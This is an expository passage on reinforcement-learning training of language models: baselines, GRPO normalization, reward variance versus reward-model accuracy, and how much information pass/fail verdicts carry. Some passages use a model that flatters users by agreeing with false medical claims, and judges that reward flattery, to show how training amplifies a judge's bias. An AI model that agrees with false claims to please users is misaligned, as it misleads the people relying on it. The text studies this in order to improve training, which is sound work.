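In practice nobody knows the expected reward for a prompt, and the simplest way to estimate it is to run the prompt several times. The leave-one-out baseline for an episode is the average reward of the *other* episodes in its group. It satisfies the independence condition because the policy samples the episodes separately. GRPO uses the average of the whole group, including the episode itself. This violates the condition but does no harm. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) points out that the resulting advantage is always $(G-1)/G$ times the leave-one-out advantage, where $G$ is the group size. If two of eight attempts pass, each pass gets an advantage of 0.857 with leave-one-out and 0.75 with the group mean. The gradient keeps its direction and shrinks by an eighth, which a slightly higher learning rate offsets.

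Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, rewrote the leave-one-out estimate in a form that contains no baseline at all. For one prompt, it is the average over all pairs of episodes $i$ and $j$ of

$$
\tfrac12\,(s_i - s_j)(r_i - r_j).
$$

Statisticians call such an average a *U-statistic* and have studied its errors since the 1940s. Pairs with equal rewards contribute nothing, and every other pair pushes the policy toward the higher-reward output and away from the lower-reward one. If two of eight attempts pass, 12 of the 28 pairs contribute.

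U-statistic theory splits the error into the noise that a perfect baseline would leave, which shrinks as $1/G$, and the extra noise from estimating the baseline, which shrinks as $1/G^2$. For large groups, the estimate is therefore about as good as one that uses the true expected reward. Zhou and colleagues also prove that no baseline depending only on the prompt does better in the limit, but their proof assumes that the reward and the squared score are uncorrelated. In the two-outcome example, this holds only at $p = 0.5$.

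In tests of error size on 500 arithmetic questions with a half-billion-parameter model, the estimate without a baseline was always the noisiest. With eight episodes per question, the group baseline was already close to the true expected reward, and with 32 or 64 the two were nearly indistinguishable.

Eight episodes per group are nearly enough to estimate the baseline. With pass rate $p$ and group size $G$, the leave-one-out average of yes-or-no rewards has a variance of $p(1-p)/(G-1)$. Venkatraman and colleagues calculate that at the worst pass rate, one half, the baseline's typical error is 0.19 with 8 episodes and 0.13 with 16. The effect of this error depends on how its variance compares with that of the reward itself, which is $p(1-p)$. If the squared score is unrelated to the reward, estimating the baseline increases the noise by a fraction $1/(G-1)$, whatever the pass rate. That is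 14% for a group of 8, 7% for 16, and 100% for 2.

### Predicting the reward instead

A critic, also called a learned value function, doesn't need repeated runs of the same prompt. It can also update its prediction during an episode, which matters most when episodes are long. If training uses the critic only as a baseline, its errors add noise but no bias, though the noise can outweigh the benefit. In experiments by Venkatraman and colleagues with a 4-billion-parameter model, an ordinary critic beat the group mean on a mixture of short reasoning puzzles, did slightly worse on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and did clearly worse on Sudoku.

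Their remedy was a *privileged critic*, which receives information that the policy never gets. The independence condition allows this as long as the information doesn't depend on the policy's next token. A reference answer qualifies because it exists before the episode begins. The other episodes in the group and their rewards also qualify, but a test result from later in the same episode doesn't. On Sudoku, the critic was given the solved grid, so it only had to check whether the moves so far were compatible with the solution. This produced the largest gain over the ordinary critic. On the program task, it was given only the other three attempts and their rewards. The privileged critic had the best results in all four comparisons, though each rests on only two or three runs. The policy's reward was the same throughout, so all of the improvement came from less noise.

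In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) didn't train a large critic. They used a simple linear model to predict the reward from the policy's own activations, and used that prediction as the baseline. Activations recorded while the policy writes an answer depend on that answer, so computing its baseline from them would bias the gradient. They therefore sampled two answers per prompt and computed each one's baseline from the activations of the other. Training with this method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics problems from 25.8 to 50.1. When they computed the baseline from the same answer instead, the score reached only 40.7.

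### Many prompts or many episodes per prompt

With a fixed number of episodes per update, larger groups mean fewer prompts. Zhou and colleagues bound the resulting error by an expression of the form

$$
\frac{c_1}{n} + \frac{c_2}{nG} + \frac{c_3}{nG^2},
$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts and $G$ the number of episodes for each. The constant $c_1$ measures how much the gradient differs between prompts, $c_2$ the noise left by a perfect baseline, and $c_3$ the cost of estimating the baseline. If the total $nG$ is fixed, the best group size is $\sqrt{c_3/c_1}$. It depends on the data and the model but not on the total budget.

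The training results support this only loosely. On grade-school mathematics with 1,024 episodes per update, groups of 32 had the highest average accuracy at every checkpoint except the first, but most of the differences were not statistically significant across five runs per group size. On harder problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, the best size was 64 for budgets of 1,024 and 2,048 episodes and 128 for a budget of 4,096, although the theory predicts no change. These were single runs, and at the largest budget the best and worst group sizes differed by less than one percentage point, so the exact optimum is uncertain.

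If a good baseline is available from elsewhere, $c_3$ disappears and the best group size falls to one. Choi and colleagues prove this for any fixed baseline that depends only on the prompt. A second episode on the same prompt averages out only the noise within that prompt, while an episode on a new prompt also averages out the differences between prompts. In their experiments, which used baselines from separate runs and kept the total number of episodes the same, gradient variance was consistently higher with eight episodes per prompt than with one, and the gap was larger when the prompts came from several subjects.

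More prompts can make up for a poor baseline. Choi and colleagues trained two models on six subjects with leave-one-out groups of two answers, where the estimated baseline doubles the noise. The models averaged 56.4 and 48.3 over 17 benchmarks, close to the 56.8 and 48.0 that DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, reached with groups of eight. Predicting the baseline from activations, again with two answers per prompt, gave 58.1 and 49.9.

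Li and colleagues found that the split mattered less. In their GRPO runs on mathematics, models trained with groups of 8 and 16 responses learned at about the same rate when the total number of responses per update was the same. This is consistent with Choi and colleagues' findings, since the range was narrow and all the problems came from one subject, where gradients presumably differ less from prompt to prompt. The total and the learning rate mattered more. From 512 to 8,192 responses per update, the model learned about as much from each response, provided that the learning rate grew with the square root of the batch size. At 16,384, it needed 1.6 times as many responses to reach the same accuracy. Doubling a batch of 1,024 without changing the learning rate also increased the number of responses needed, by 67%.

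Extra episodes on one prompt may also add few new directions to the gradient. Mishra and colleagues measured how many independent directions the episodes in a group effectively contributed to the gradient of a 4-billion-parameter model. They found about two, whether the group had 2, 4 or 8 episodes. The model still learned faster with larger groups, which they attribute to a better estimate of the difference between correct and incorrect answers.

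### Dividing by the standard deviation

Subtracting the group mean is harmless, but the original GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, and this changes what training optimizes. For yes-or-no rewards and large groups, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so each prompt contributes

$$
\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\; 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}
$$

instead of $\nabla_\theta\, p$. Zhou and colleagues credit Davis and Recht with proving that GRPO maximizes an arcsine transform of the expected reward. Raising a pass rate from 1% to 2% is then worth about four times as much as raising one from 50% to 51%, although both add the same amount to the average pass rate. Very easy prompts gain as much weight as very hard ones.

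Group size limits the effect. In a group of 8 with at least one pass and one fail, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the advantages by between 2 and 3.02. In a group of 64, the maximum is 8.06. Enlarging the groups to get a better baseline therefore also shifts the training objective toward very easy and very hard problems.

Some developers may want that emphasis on hard problems, but dividing by the standard deviation is harder to defend for graded scores, because it magnifies the judge's noise most when the real differences within a group are smallest. Suppose a judge model grades eight essays of equal quality and its scores vary randomly by about 0.01. Subtracting the mean leaves advantages of about 0.01, which barely move the policy. Dividing by the standard deviation then raises them to about 1, as large as in a group whose scores differ by 0.3 because some essays are much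 better than others.

Dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards also erases differences in severity between prompts. Suppose seven of eight replies to a prompt are harmless and score 0. If the eighth is a rude remark that scores −1, its normalized advantage is −2.65. If it instead gives working instructions for making a poison and scores −100, its normalized advantage is still −2.65. Subtracting the mean without dividing would give advantages of −0.875 and −87.5. Normalization preserves the relative severity of replies to the same prompt, but across prompts it doesn't push the policy harder away from the worse reply. Dividing the whole batch by one common number would keep the proportions. When a developer combines several rewards, normalizing each one before adding them can also give different advantages from normalizing their sum.

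### Baselines and commitment

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Beyond variance reduction* that judging a baseline only by how much noise it leaves misses part of what it does. Two baselines equally far above and below $b^*$, the baseline that minimizes variance, give the same variance but can lead to very different policies.

A low baseline gives most sampled actions a positive advantage, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat them, even the mediocre ones. Chung and colleagues call this *committal* behavior. A high baseline makes the policy less likely to repeat most of what it tries, so it explores for longer. The judge that scores a pass as 11 and a fail as 10 produces committal behavior when there is no baseline. Every failing program then makes the policy more likely to fail again, and only the larger updates from passing programs correct this on average.

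Chung and colleagues trained a policy to choose among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that picked the best action less than 1% of the time. They ran the training 15 times with each baseline. Some runs got permanently stuck on the 0.7 action with the minimum-variance baseline, and so did some with a baseline 0.5 lower. With a baseline 0.5 higher, which is just as noisy as the lower one, every run ended at the best action. Using the average reward as the baseline also led to the best action, even though it gives higher variance than the minimum-variance baseline. They also proved that in some three-action problems, training with the minimum-variance baseline has a positive probability of getting stuck, while training with a noisier baseline always reaches the best action. The minimum-variance baseline can be lower than the second-best reward, in which case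 each draw of the second-best action makes that action more likely.

These proofs concern *natural policy gradient*, a variant that in this setting divides each update by the probability of the sampled action, so rare actions cause very large steps. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that the variance of this method is unbounded with or without a baseline, so baselines can't be helping there by reducing variance. With the expected reward as its baseline, the method still converges to the best policy, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps. The paper's explanation is that the baseline makes updates less aggressive.

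It is unclear how far this applies to language models. These models normally train with ordinary gradients, for which Chung and colleagues proved convergence in a two-action case, although their experiments showed similar committal behavior. The group mean is also a fairly safe baseline by their standard. With yes-or-no rewards, it lies between 0 and 1 in any mixed group, so a pass always gets a positive advantage and a fail a negative one. Their argument is mainly a reason not to replace the mean with a lower baseline just to get the noise reduction predicted by the formula for $b^*$.

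### What no baseline can repair

A baseline subtracts the same number from the score of every output to a prompt, so it can correct only errors that all those outputs share. If a judge scores every output 0.2 too high, the baseline removes the error. If the judge overrates only answers that flatter the user, those answers keep their 0.2 advantage after the subtraction, and a better baseline makes training follow the judge's mistake more precisely. Random errors in individual verdicts also remain, because nothing known before the verdict can predict them.

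A baseline also can't supply successes that the policy hasn't produced. At a pass rate of 1%, a batch of 100 episodes contains no pass 37% of the time. If all the episodes share one prompt and the baseline is the group mean, such a batch gives no gradient. If the baseline is the true expected reward, each failed episode has an advantage of −0.01, which makes that output slightly less likely but provides no information about which untried outputs would pass.

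If every output the policy is likely to write gets the same reward, the best baseline removes all the noise and leaves a gradient estimate of exactly zero. The policy can then learn from the prompt only if it produces different outputs or the judge gives different rewards to the ones it already produces.

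## Accurate judgments that barely separate the policy's outputs

Suppose a language model habitually agrees with users' medical claims. A developer samples eight replies to one such prompt, all eight agree with the user, and a careful judge scores them between 0.20 and 0.22 out of 1. The scores are correct, because every reply is bad and some are slightly worse than others. They still produce almost no gradient, because the gradient depends on the differences between the scores, not on how low they all are.

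### How the spread of rewards limits the gradient

The simplest policy that shows this has a separate adjustable number $\theta_y$, called a *logit*, for every possible output $y$ to one prompt. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$
\pi(y) = \frac{e^{\theta_y}}{\sum_z e^{\theta_z}} .
$$

The derivative of $\log \pi(z)$ with respect to $\theta_y$ is $1-\pi(y)$ if $z$ is the output $y$, and $-\pi(y)$ otherwise. Putting this into the score-function identity, with $V$ for the expected reward, gives

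$$
\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,r(y) - \pi(y)\sum_z \pi(z)\,r(z) = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big).
$$

An output's logit therefore moves in proportion to how likely the output already is and how far its reward lies from the average. Since $\pi(y)^2$ is never larger than $\pi(y)$, the squared length of the gradient satisfies

$$
\|\nabla V\|^2 = \sum_y \pi(y)^2\big(r(y)-V\big)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\big(r(y)-V\big)^2 = \operatorname{Var}(r),
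$$

so the gradient is never longer than the standard deviation of the reward. The limit is the same whether the replies average 0.2 or 0.9.

Suppose a policy produces four equally likely replies with true qualities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One judge ranks them perfectly but scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. Another swaps the two worst replies, scoring them 1/3, 0, 2/3 and 1. The first judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.011 and give a gradient of length 0.0056, compared with 0.373 and 0.186 for the second. At the same learning rate, training on the second judge's scores initially raises true quality about 27 times as fast, despite the ranking error.

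Multiplying the first judge's scores by 33 would fix this example completely. Rescaling helps much less in real training, which has many prompts, imperfect scores and a gradient estimated from samples.

### The bound for language models

A language model has no separate logit for each output, since all its outputs share the same parameters. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for rewards between −1 and 1, the gradient for a single prompt $x$ satisfies

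$$
\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}.
$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's outputs to that prompt. $L$ is the output length in tokens, which appears in the bound because an output's score is a sum with one term per token. The factor $\gamma$ measures the largest effect, over all positions in all texts, that a small change in the parameters can have on the next token's logits. The 6 is a constant from the proof. If $\sigma$ falls by a factor of 1,000 and nothing else changes, the bound falls by a factor of 100.

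The power 2/3 makes the bound looser than necessary. Wang and colleagues showed that the gradient also has a bound proportional to $\sigma$ itself, because it is a covariance between reward and score. For a softmax model, the constant can be calculated. Different tokens' contributions to the score are uncorrelated, and each has a root-mean-square length of at most $\gamma$, so the gradient's length is at most $\sqrt{L}\,\gamma\,\sigma$.

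Both versions show that the gradient must vanish along with the spread, however low the average reward is. They don't predict the size of a particular model's gradient, because $\gamma$ is hard to measure and may be large. Razin and colleagues proved a similar result for PPO.

### Why a larger step doesn't help

Adam, the standard optimizer for these models, rescales the update to each parameter according to the recent size of its gradients. This doesn't boost a prompt with a tiny gradient relative to the other prompts, because Adam receives the gradient of the whole batch, after the contributions of all the prompts have been added together. If one prompt contributes 1 to a parameter's gradient and another contributes 0.001, Adam multiplies both by the same factor. A higher learning rate also scales both equally, so a rate high enough for the second prompt to matter would make the update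 from the first overshoot.

If every prompt in the batch had the same small spread, Adam would restore the step size. The regularizers, whose gradients don't shrink with the spread, would then make up much of the step.

The 2023 experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, which were small and old even then, on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, the rewards for many prompts had a low average and almost no spread. These included NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a text, and ToTTo, which asks for a one-sentence description of a table. The pretrained model often continued the input instead of doing the task, so nearly all its likely outputs earned the same low reward.

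On NarrativeQA, PPO with the default settings reached an average training reward of 0.101. Multiplying the learning rate by 10, 100 and 1,000 lowered the reward to 0.012, 0.053 and 0.039. Sampling more randomly and adding a bonus for varied output didn't help either. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate reference answers, PPO reached 0.537. In some datasets, imitating answers to only 1% of the prompts, with 40% of the usual training steps, was enough for PPO to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after full supervised training.

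High learning rates can also fail because they make training unstable, and PPO may never have sampled a good answer. Razin and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test on classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the gradient exactly. They first trained a classifier to spread its probability evenly over several labels for each example, and then rewarded only one label. When the rewarded label was among those the classifier already favored, reinforcement learning had no difficulty. When all the likely labels earned −1, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time even with exact gradients, although imitation quickly solved both groups of examples.

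### Why imitation doesn't stall

Suppose only one output, $y^*$, earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. The expected reward is then $\pi(y^*)$, and its gradient is

$$
\nabla \pi(y^*) = \pi(y^*)\,\nabla \log \pi(y^*).
$$

Imitation raises $\log \pi(y^*)$ directly, so its gradient points in the same direction but lacks the factor $\pi(y^*)$. If the model gives the right answer a probability of one in a million, the imitation gradient is a million times longer. In the policy with one logit per output, imitation raises the logit of $y^*$ at a rate of $1-\pi(y^*)$, which is close to its maximum when $\pi(y^*)$ is near 0.

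The 2023 paper proves that, in a simplified linear model, reinforcement learning needs time at least proportional to $1/\sigma^2$ to learn the correct label, while imitation needs at most a constant multiple of $\ln(1/\sigma)$. For $\sigma = 0.01$, ignoring constants, the two bounds are 10,000 and about 4.6.

Imitation has this advantage because somebody supplies $y^*$. In the medical example, training on a few written replies that politely correct the user might be enough to make some of the next eight samples contradict the false claim, and the judge would then have both good and bad replies to separate.

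### Accuracy and separation in reward models

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of output pairs that it ranks in the right order. Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores, but the gradient does. In their 2025 paper, Razin and colleagues worked out what this means for training time. For the expected reward on a prompt to rise by a given amount, training needs time at least proportional to

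$$
\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3},
$$

where the average covers all the training prompts and the variance is that of the starting policy's rewards. This holds for the score that training maximizes and for the true quality alike. A small gradient at the start doesn't imply slow training by itself, because the gradient could grow rapidly once the policy begins to move. The proof rules this out by showing that low variance makes the higher derivatives small too.

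The actual delay can be longer than this lower bound. If a judge's scores all shrink tenfold, their variance falls by a factor of 100 and the bound rises by a factor of only 4.6, but training takes ten times as long with exact gradients, small steps at a fixed learning rate and no regularizers.

A policy can therefore improve more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model than with an inaccurate one. Razin and colleagues prove that for any starting policy with one logit per output, some perfectly accurate reward model makes progress arbitrarily slow, while an inaccurate one that misranks almost every pair of outputs makes it fast. The inaccurate model scores a single good output much higher than all the others. This construction is extreme, but a more general version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy.

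The best reward model also depends on the policy. Suppose a question has two good answers, and one reward model rewards only the first while another rewards only the second. A policy that sometimes writes the first answer and almost never the second will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the other. A benchmark that ranks reward models regardless of the policy therefore can't show which one will train a given policy fastest.

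To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Human judgments at this scale would have cost too much, so they used scores from an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true scores. They trained five reward models on pairs of outputs labeled with those scores, varying how many of the pairs came from the policy. A sixth reward model used the true scores but moved them closer together without changing their order. All the scores were on a common scale.

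| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy outputs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| True scores, squeezed together | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True scores | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

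Training on the squeezed scores increased the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training on the true scores. After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy on the policy's outputs correlated at −0.28 with the gain in true reward, while the average of variance and overall accuracy correlated at 0.94.

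These correlations come from only about half a dozen reward models. One was deliberately made accurate but flat, which helps explain the negative correlation for accuracy. Accuracy also mattered more as training went on. With an imperfect reward model, the true reward leveled off sooner and sometimes began to fall.

The table also suggests training the reward model on the policy's own outputs as a remedy, since this doubled the variance and improved accuracy on those outputs. A benchmark built from other models' outputs would have ranked the reward model trained entirely on the policy's outputs last of the five, and the one trained on none of them first.

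A second experiment used four public reward models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to train several policies with up to 3 billion parameters. The best reward model differed from policy to policy. One reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, produced the highest variance for every policy and the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate and didn't produce the largest gain in true reward.

### When the spread disappears during training

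A judge can separate the outputs well at the start and still leave the policy stuck later. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the factor $\pi(y)$ in the gradient, which is the policy's probability of writing $y$. Suppose the best answer gets a reward of 1, a mediocre one gets 0.8 and many bad ones get −1. The policy writes the best answer 1% of the time, the mediocre one 30% and a bad one 69%. The average reward is −0.44, so the best answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.0144 and the mediocre one's at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372. The mediocre answer's logit rises about 26 times as fast because the policy writes that answer more often.

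The reward variance shrinks as the mediocre answer takes over. It is 0.70 at the start, but would be only 0.00004 if the policy wrote the mediocre answer 99.9% of the time and the best answer otherwise. Giving the mediocre answer −1 instead would reduce the initial variance to 0.04 but make training faster, because only the best answer would then score above average. Shang and colleagues prove, assuming exact gradients and a simple softmax policy, that a mediocre answer can delay training for arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. Initial variance therefore doesn't fully predict training speed, even when the scores are perfectly accurate.

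They found a similar effect when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to follow two formatting instructions at once. With half credit for each instruction, the model sometimes learned only the one it already followed more often. Rewarding only responses that followed both could teach it both. When the model initially followed the two about equally often, either reward usually worked.

They also tested whether a better measure of accuracy could predict how much training with a reward model improves a policy. The measure excluded ranking errors where the wrongly favored output still scored below the policy's average, because such outputs generally lose probability anyway. Across 13 reward models and four policies, it usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative.

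### Spread without information

These bounds hold whether or not the differences between scores are correct. If a judge reverses the true scores, the variance stays the same and the gradient points in the opposite direction, so the policy gets worse as fast as it would have improved. Among judges that reward the wrong thing, one whose scores barely vary does less damage in a given training time.

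Randomness can also produce spread in rewards. Wang and colleagues trained agents only on prompts with high reward variance in FrozenLake, a game where the agent may slip and move in an unintended direction. This selection helped when up to half of the game's transitions were random, but the benefit disappeared at 80% to 100%, when much of the variance reflected luck.

Multiplying a judge's scores by a constant adds no information either. It multiplies the expected gradient, the sampling noise and the judge's own errors by the same factor. Razin and colleagues tried it in preliminary experiments and saw no change in the overall pattern. If a score is the true quality $f$ plus an independent error with variance $\tau^2$, the share of the variance that reflects real differences is

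$$
\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{\operatorname{Var}(f)+\tau^2}.
$$

If the real differences and the errors both have a standard deviation of 0.01, this share is one half, and rescaling the rewards doesn't change it. Scaling up one prompt's rewards does give that prompt more weight relative to other prompts and to the regularizers, which is useful if the small differences are real.

*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) proposes a subtler adjustment that spreads out the scores in a group while keeping their average and order. This changes the relative gaps between scores but still relies on the judge's original ranking, so if two scores differ only by chance, the adjustment can enlarge that difference too.

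GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which automatically enlarges small differences between them. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of a model's writing when the rewards came from a learned reward model. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes the same problem in image generation, where common reward models give nearly identical scores to different images made from one prompt. Training then optimizes the generator for trivial differences, so its score keeps rising while the images get worse.

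A combined rubric score can also hide differences in the judge's scores for individual criteria, because two answers with opposite strengths can get the same total. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) measured an average variance of 0.10 for the combined score, compared with 0.20 for instruction following or context awareness alone. Averaging several criteria also cancels some of the judge's random errors, so only part of the lower variance is lost information.

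Inaccurate rewards are still not preferable in general. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) compared several kinds of reward across two model families, including a reward for agreeing with the model's own majority answer, and found that correct rewards gave the largest improvement in every task domain. In tasks with checkable answers, a correct reward gives right and wrong answers clearly different scores, so accuracy and separation rarely conflict.

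### Choosing prompts the judge can separate

Developers can also use their episodes on prompts where the scores already differ. Wang and colleagues sorted prompts for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, by reward variance and trained a separate model on each quarter. The success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%, from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest. In another test, dropping low-variance prompts before each PPO update raised the best success rate from 12.9% to 28.9%.

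*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2026) starts with a few episodes for every prompt, then gives more to the prompts with the highest reward variance. On mathematics, this reached a target accuracy with up to 2.3 times fewer episodes than the comparison methods. The rewards were binary, a special case in which the pass rate alone determines the variance.

Selection saves computation but teaches the policy nothing about the prompts it removes. It would drop the medical prompt, and the model might go on agreeing with the user. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) instead adapts the prompts to the current policy so that rubric scores differ more between the policy's outputs. It also describes DR Tulu, an earlier system that keeps the prompts and revises the rubric as the policy improves. A finer rubric could separate the eight agreeable replies by how dangerous their advice is,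 but none of the replies would show the policy how to disagree.

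## What a yes-or-no verdict can teach

If a judge can only pass or fail an output, any two rewards are either equal or one point apart, so how much the rewards vary between the policy's outputs to a prompt depends only on the pass rate $p$.

### Pass rates and wasted groups

The variance of a pass-or-fail reward is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy passes. It peaks at 0.25 when the policy passes half the time and falls to zero as the policy approaches always passing or always failing.

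GRPO gets no signal from a *zero-variance group*, in which every episode gets the same reward. All $G$ episodes pass with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the chance of such a group is

$$
p^G + (1-p)^G .
$$

| Pass rate | Reward variance | Zero-variance groups, $G=8$ | Average information per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% | 1 bit |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 10% | 0.81 bits |
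| 0.1 | 0.09 | 43% | 0.47 bits |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 92% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 99% | 0.01 bits |

A pass rate of 90% gives the same values as one of 10%. Larger groups help, but slowly. At a pass rate of 1%, 53% of groups of 64 still have no variance.

Groups whose verdicts are all the same waste computation, but they don't bias the gradient. If training subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the estimate still points in the right direction on average. At a pass rate of 1%, the entire gradient comes from the 8% of groups that contain both verdicts.

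Training sets can contain many such prompts. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) had an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model attempt 37,970 mathematics problems eight times each. On 51.4% of them, the eight attempts were all right or all wrong. DAPO discards such groups and samples more until the batch is full, which requires extra episodes. Koyluoglu instead sorted the problems into bins by the untrained model's results, kept a running estimate of how much the rewards in each bin varied, and drew mostly from the bins with the highest estimates. In 250 updates, this raised accuracy from 37.5% to 42.9%, compared with 41.6% for random selection. DAPO needed about twice as many episodes to reach the same accuracy.

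### How much information a verdict carries

Information theory measures a message by how surprising it is. A pass carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits and a failure carries $\log_2(1/(1-p))$. The average is the *entropy* of the verdict:

$$
H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).
$$

When half of all attempts pass, each verdict carries one bit of information. When only 1% pass, a pass carries 6.6 bits, but the other 99% of verdicts are failures that carry 0.014 bits each, so the average is 0.08 bits per verdict.

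This entropy limits what policy-gradient training can learn about the judge's standards from one episode. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) proves this. An episode contributes the gradient of its log-probability times its advantage. The judge influences only the advantage, so anything an update reveals about what the judge rewards must come through that one number. The limit does not depend on model size. Other algorithms could learn more from the same episode, for instance by training the model to predict how its environment responds.

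Thinking Machines, an AI company, used this argument to estimate how much a whole training run can teach a model. Training on about 10,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with 32 attempts at each, provides at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million episodes and so received at most 5.3 million bits. Both figures assume that every verdict carries one full bit, which happens only when the pass rate is one half. If every problem had a pass rate of 10%, the MATH figure would fall to about 150,000 bits.

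If so little information comes in, the change to the model should fit into few parameters. One can test this with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the model's weight matrices and adds to each one the product of two thin trainable matrices. At rank 1, the smallest setting, these are a single column and a single row. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, that leaves about 3 million trainable parameters, still almost ten times the number of bits in the MATH run. Thinking Machines found that rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights, on both MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In supervised training, where every token carries information, low-rank adapters fell behind full training after a number of steps that depended on their rank.

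*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training only 13 numbers with reinforcement learning. Training 120 numbers raised it to 95%. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. The 13-number reinforcement learning run used about 90,000 verdicts (7,500 problems, four attempts at each, three passes through the data), yet everything it learned fits into 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Most of the information in those verdicts was therefore redundant or unnecessary for the gain, and a run can learn far less than the entropy limit allows.

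### Whether so few bits are enough

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares these numbers with next-token prediction, which language models first use to learn from text. Each token of text supplies at most 16 bits early in training and about 3 later. A reasoning episode of 10,000 tokens yields at most one bit, as does a long agent task, which may take a million tokens. By this estimate, moving from next-token prediction to reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

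When pass rates are low, a verdict provides even less information relative to the correct answer. Suppose a model gives the correct one-token answer to a question a probability of 1 in 100,000. Seeing that answer provides 16.6 bits, while a verdict on the model's own guess provides 0.00018 bits on average.

However, counting bits ignores what they are about. Much of the information in a text concerns wording and incidental facts, whereas a verdict concerns only whether the output succeeded. Morris and colleagues argue that this makes the signal easy to separate from noise. Features of an output that affect success correlate with the reward, so their effects add up over many samples, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel. A demonstration doesn't indicate which of its tokens matter, so the model has to learn them all. Their comparison with supervised training supports this, although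 the model didn't write the worked solutions itself, which may have made them harder to learn with so few parameters.

The two positions are largely compatible, because one concerns the number of bits per unit of computation and the other the value of each bit. The Oxford essay acknowledges that its figures are upper limits and that a lot of internet text has very little value. Its best guess is that the shortage of bits makes the gains narrow, so that a model improves greatly on the tasks it practices and much less on others. The adapter experiments can't settle whether the gains are narrow, because the models were both trained and tested on mathematics.

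On either view, reinforcement learning needs a strong starting model. A policy that never passes always gets the same verdict, which gives it no information to learn from. Even when verdicts vary, a few hundred bits can adjust an ability the model nearly has but can't teach it a language from scratch. Morris and colleagues' model already solved three quarters of the test problems. They also found that Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models, possibly because Qwen's original training included similar problems.

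### Many policies with a perfect score

Suppose a problem has 50 correct solutions. A policy that always writes the same one earns the full reward of 1, and so does a policy that writes all 50 equally often. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that infinitely many policies maximize a binary reward this way, and that the expected reward gives no basis for preferring any of them.

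Training still tends toward policies that favor a few correct answers, because common correct answers are reinforced faster than rare ones. If a policy with one logit per output gives one correct answer a probability of 30% and another 3%, the first answer's logit rises ten times as fast, even though the judge rates both answers equally.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model can break the tie. If the penalty has strength $\beta$ and the policy could represent any distribution, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and keep the correct answers in their original proportions relative to one another. As $\beta$ approaches zero, this policy approaches the starting model with its wrong answers removed, which Dymetman calls the *filtered model*.

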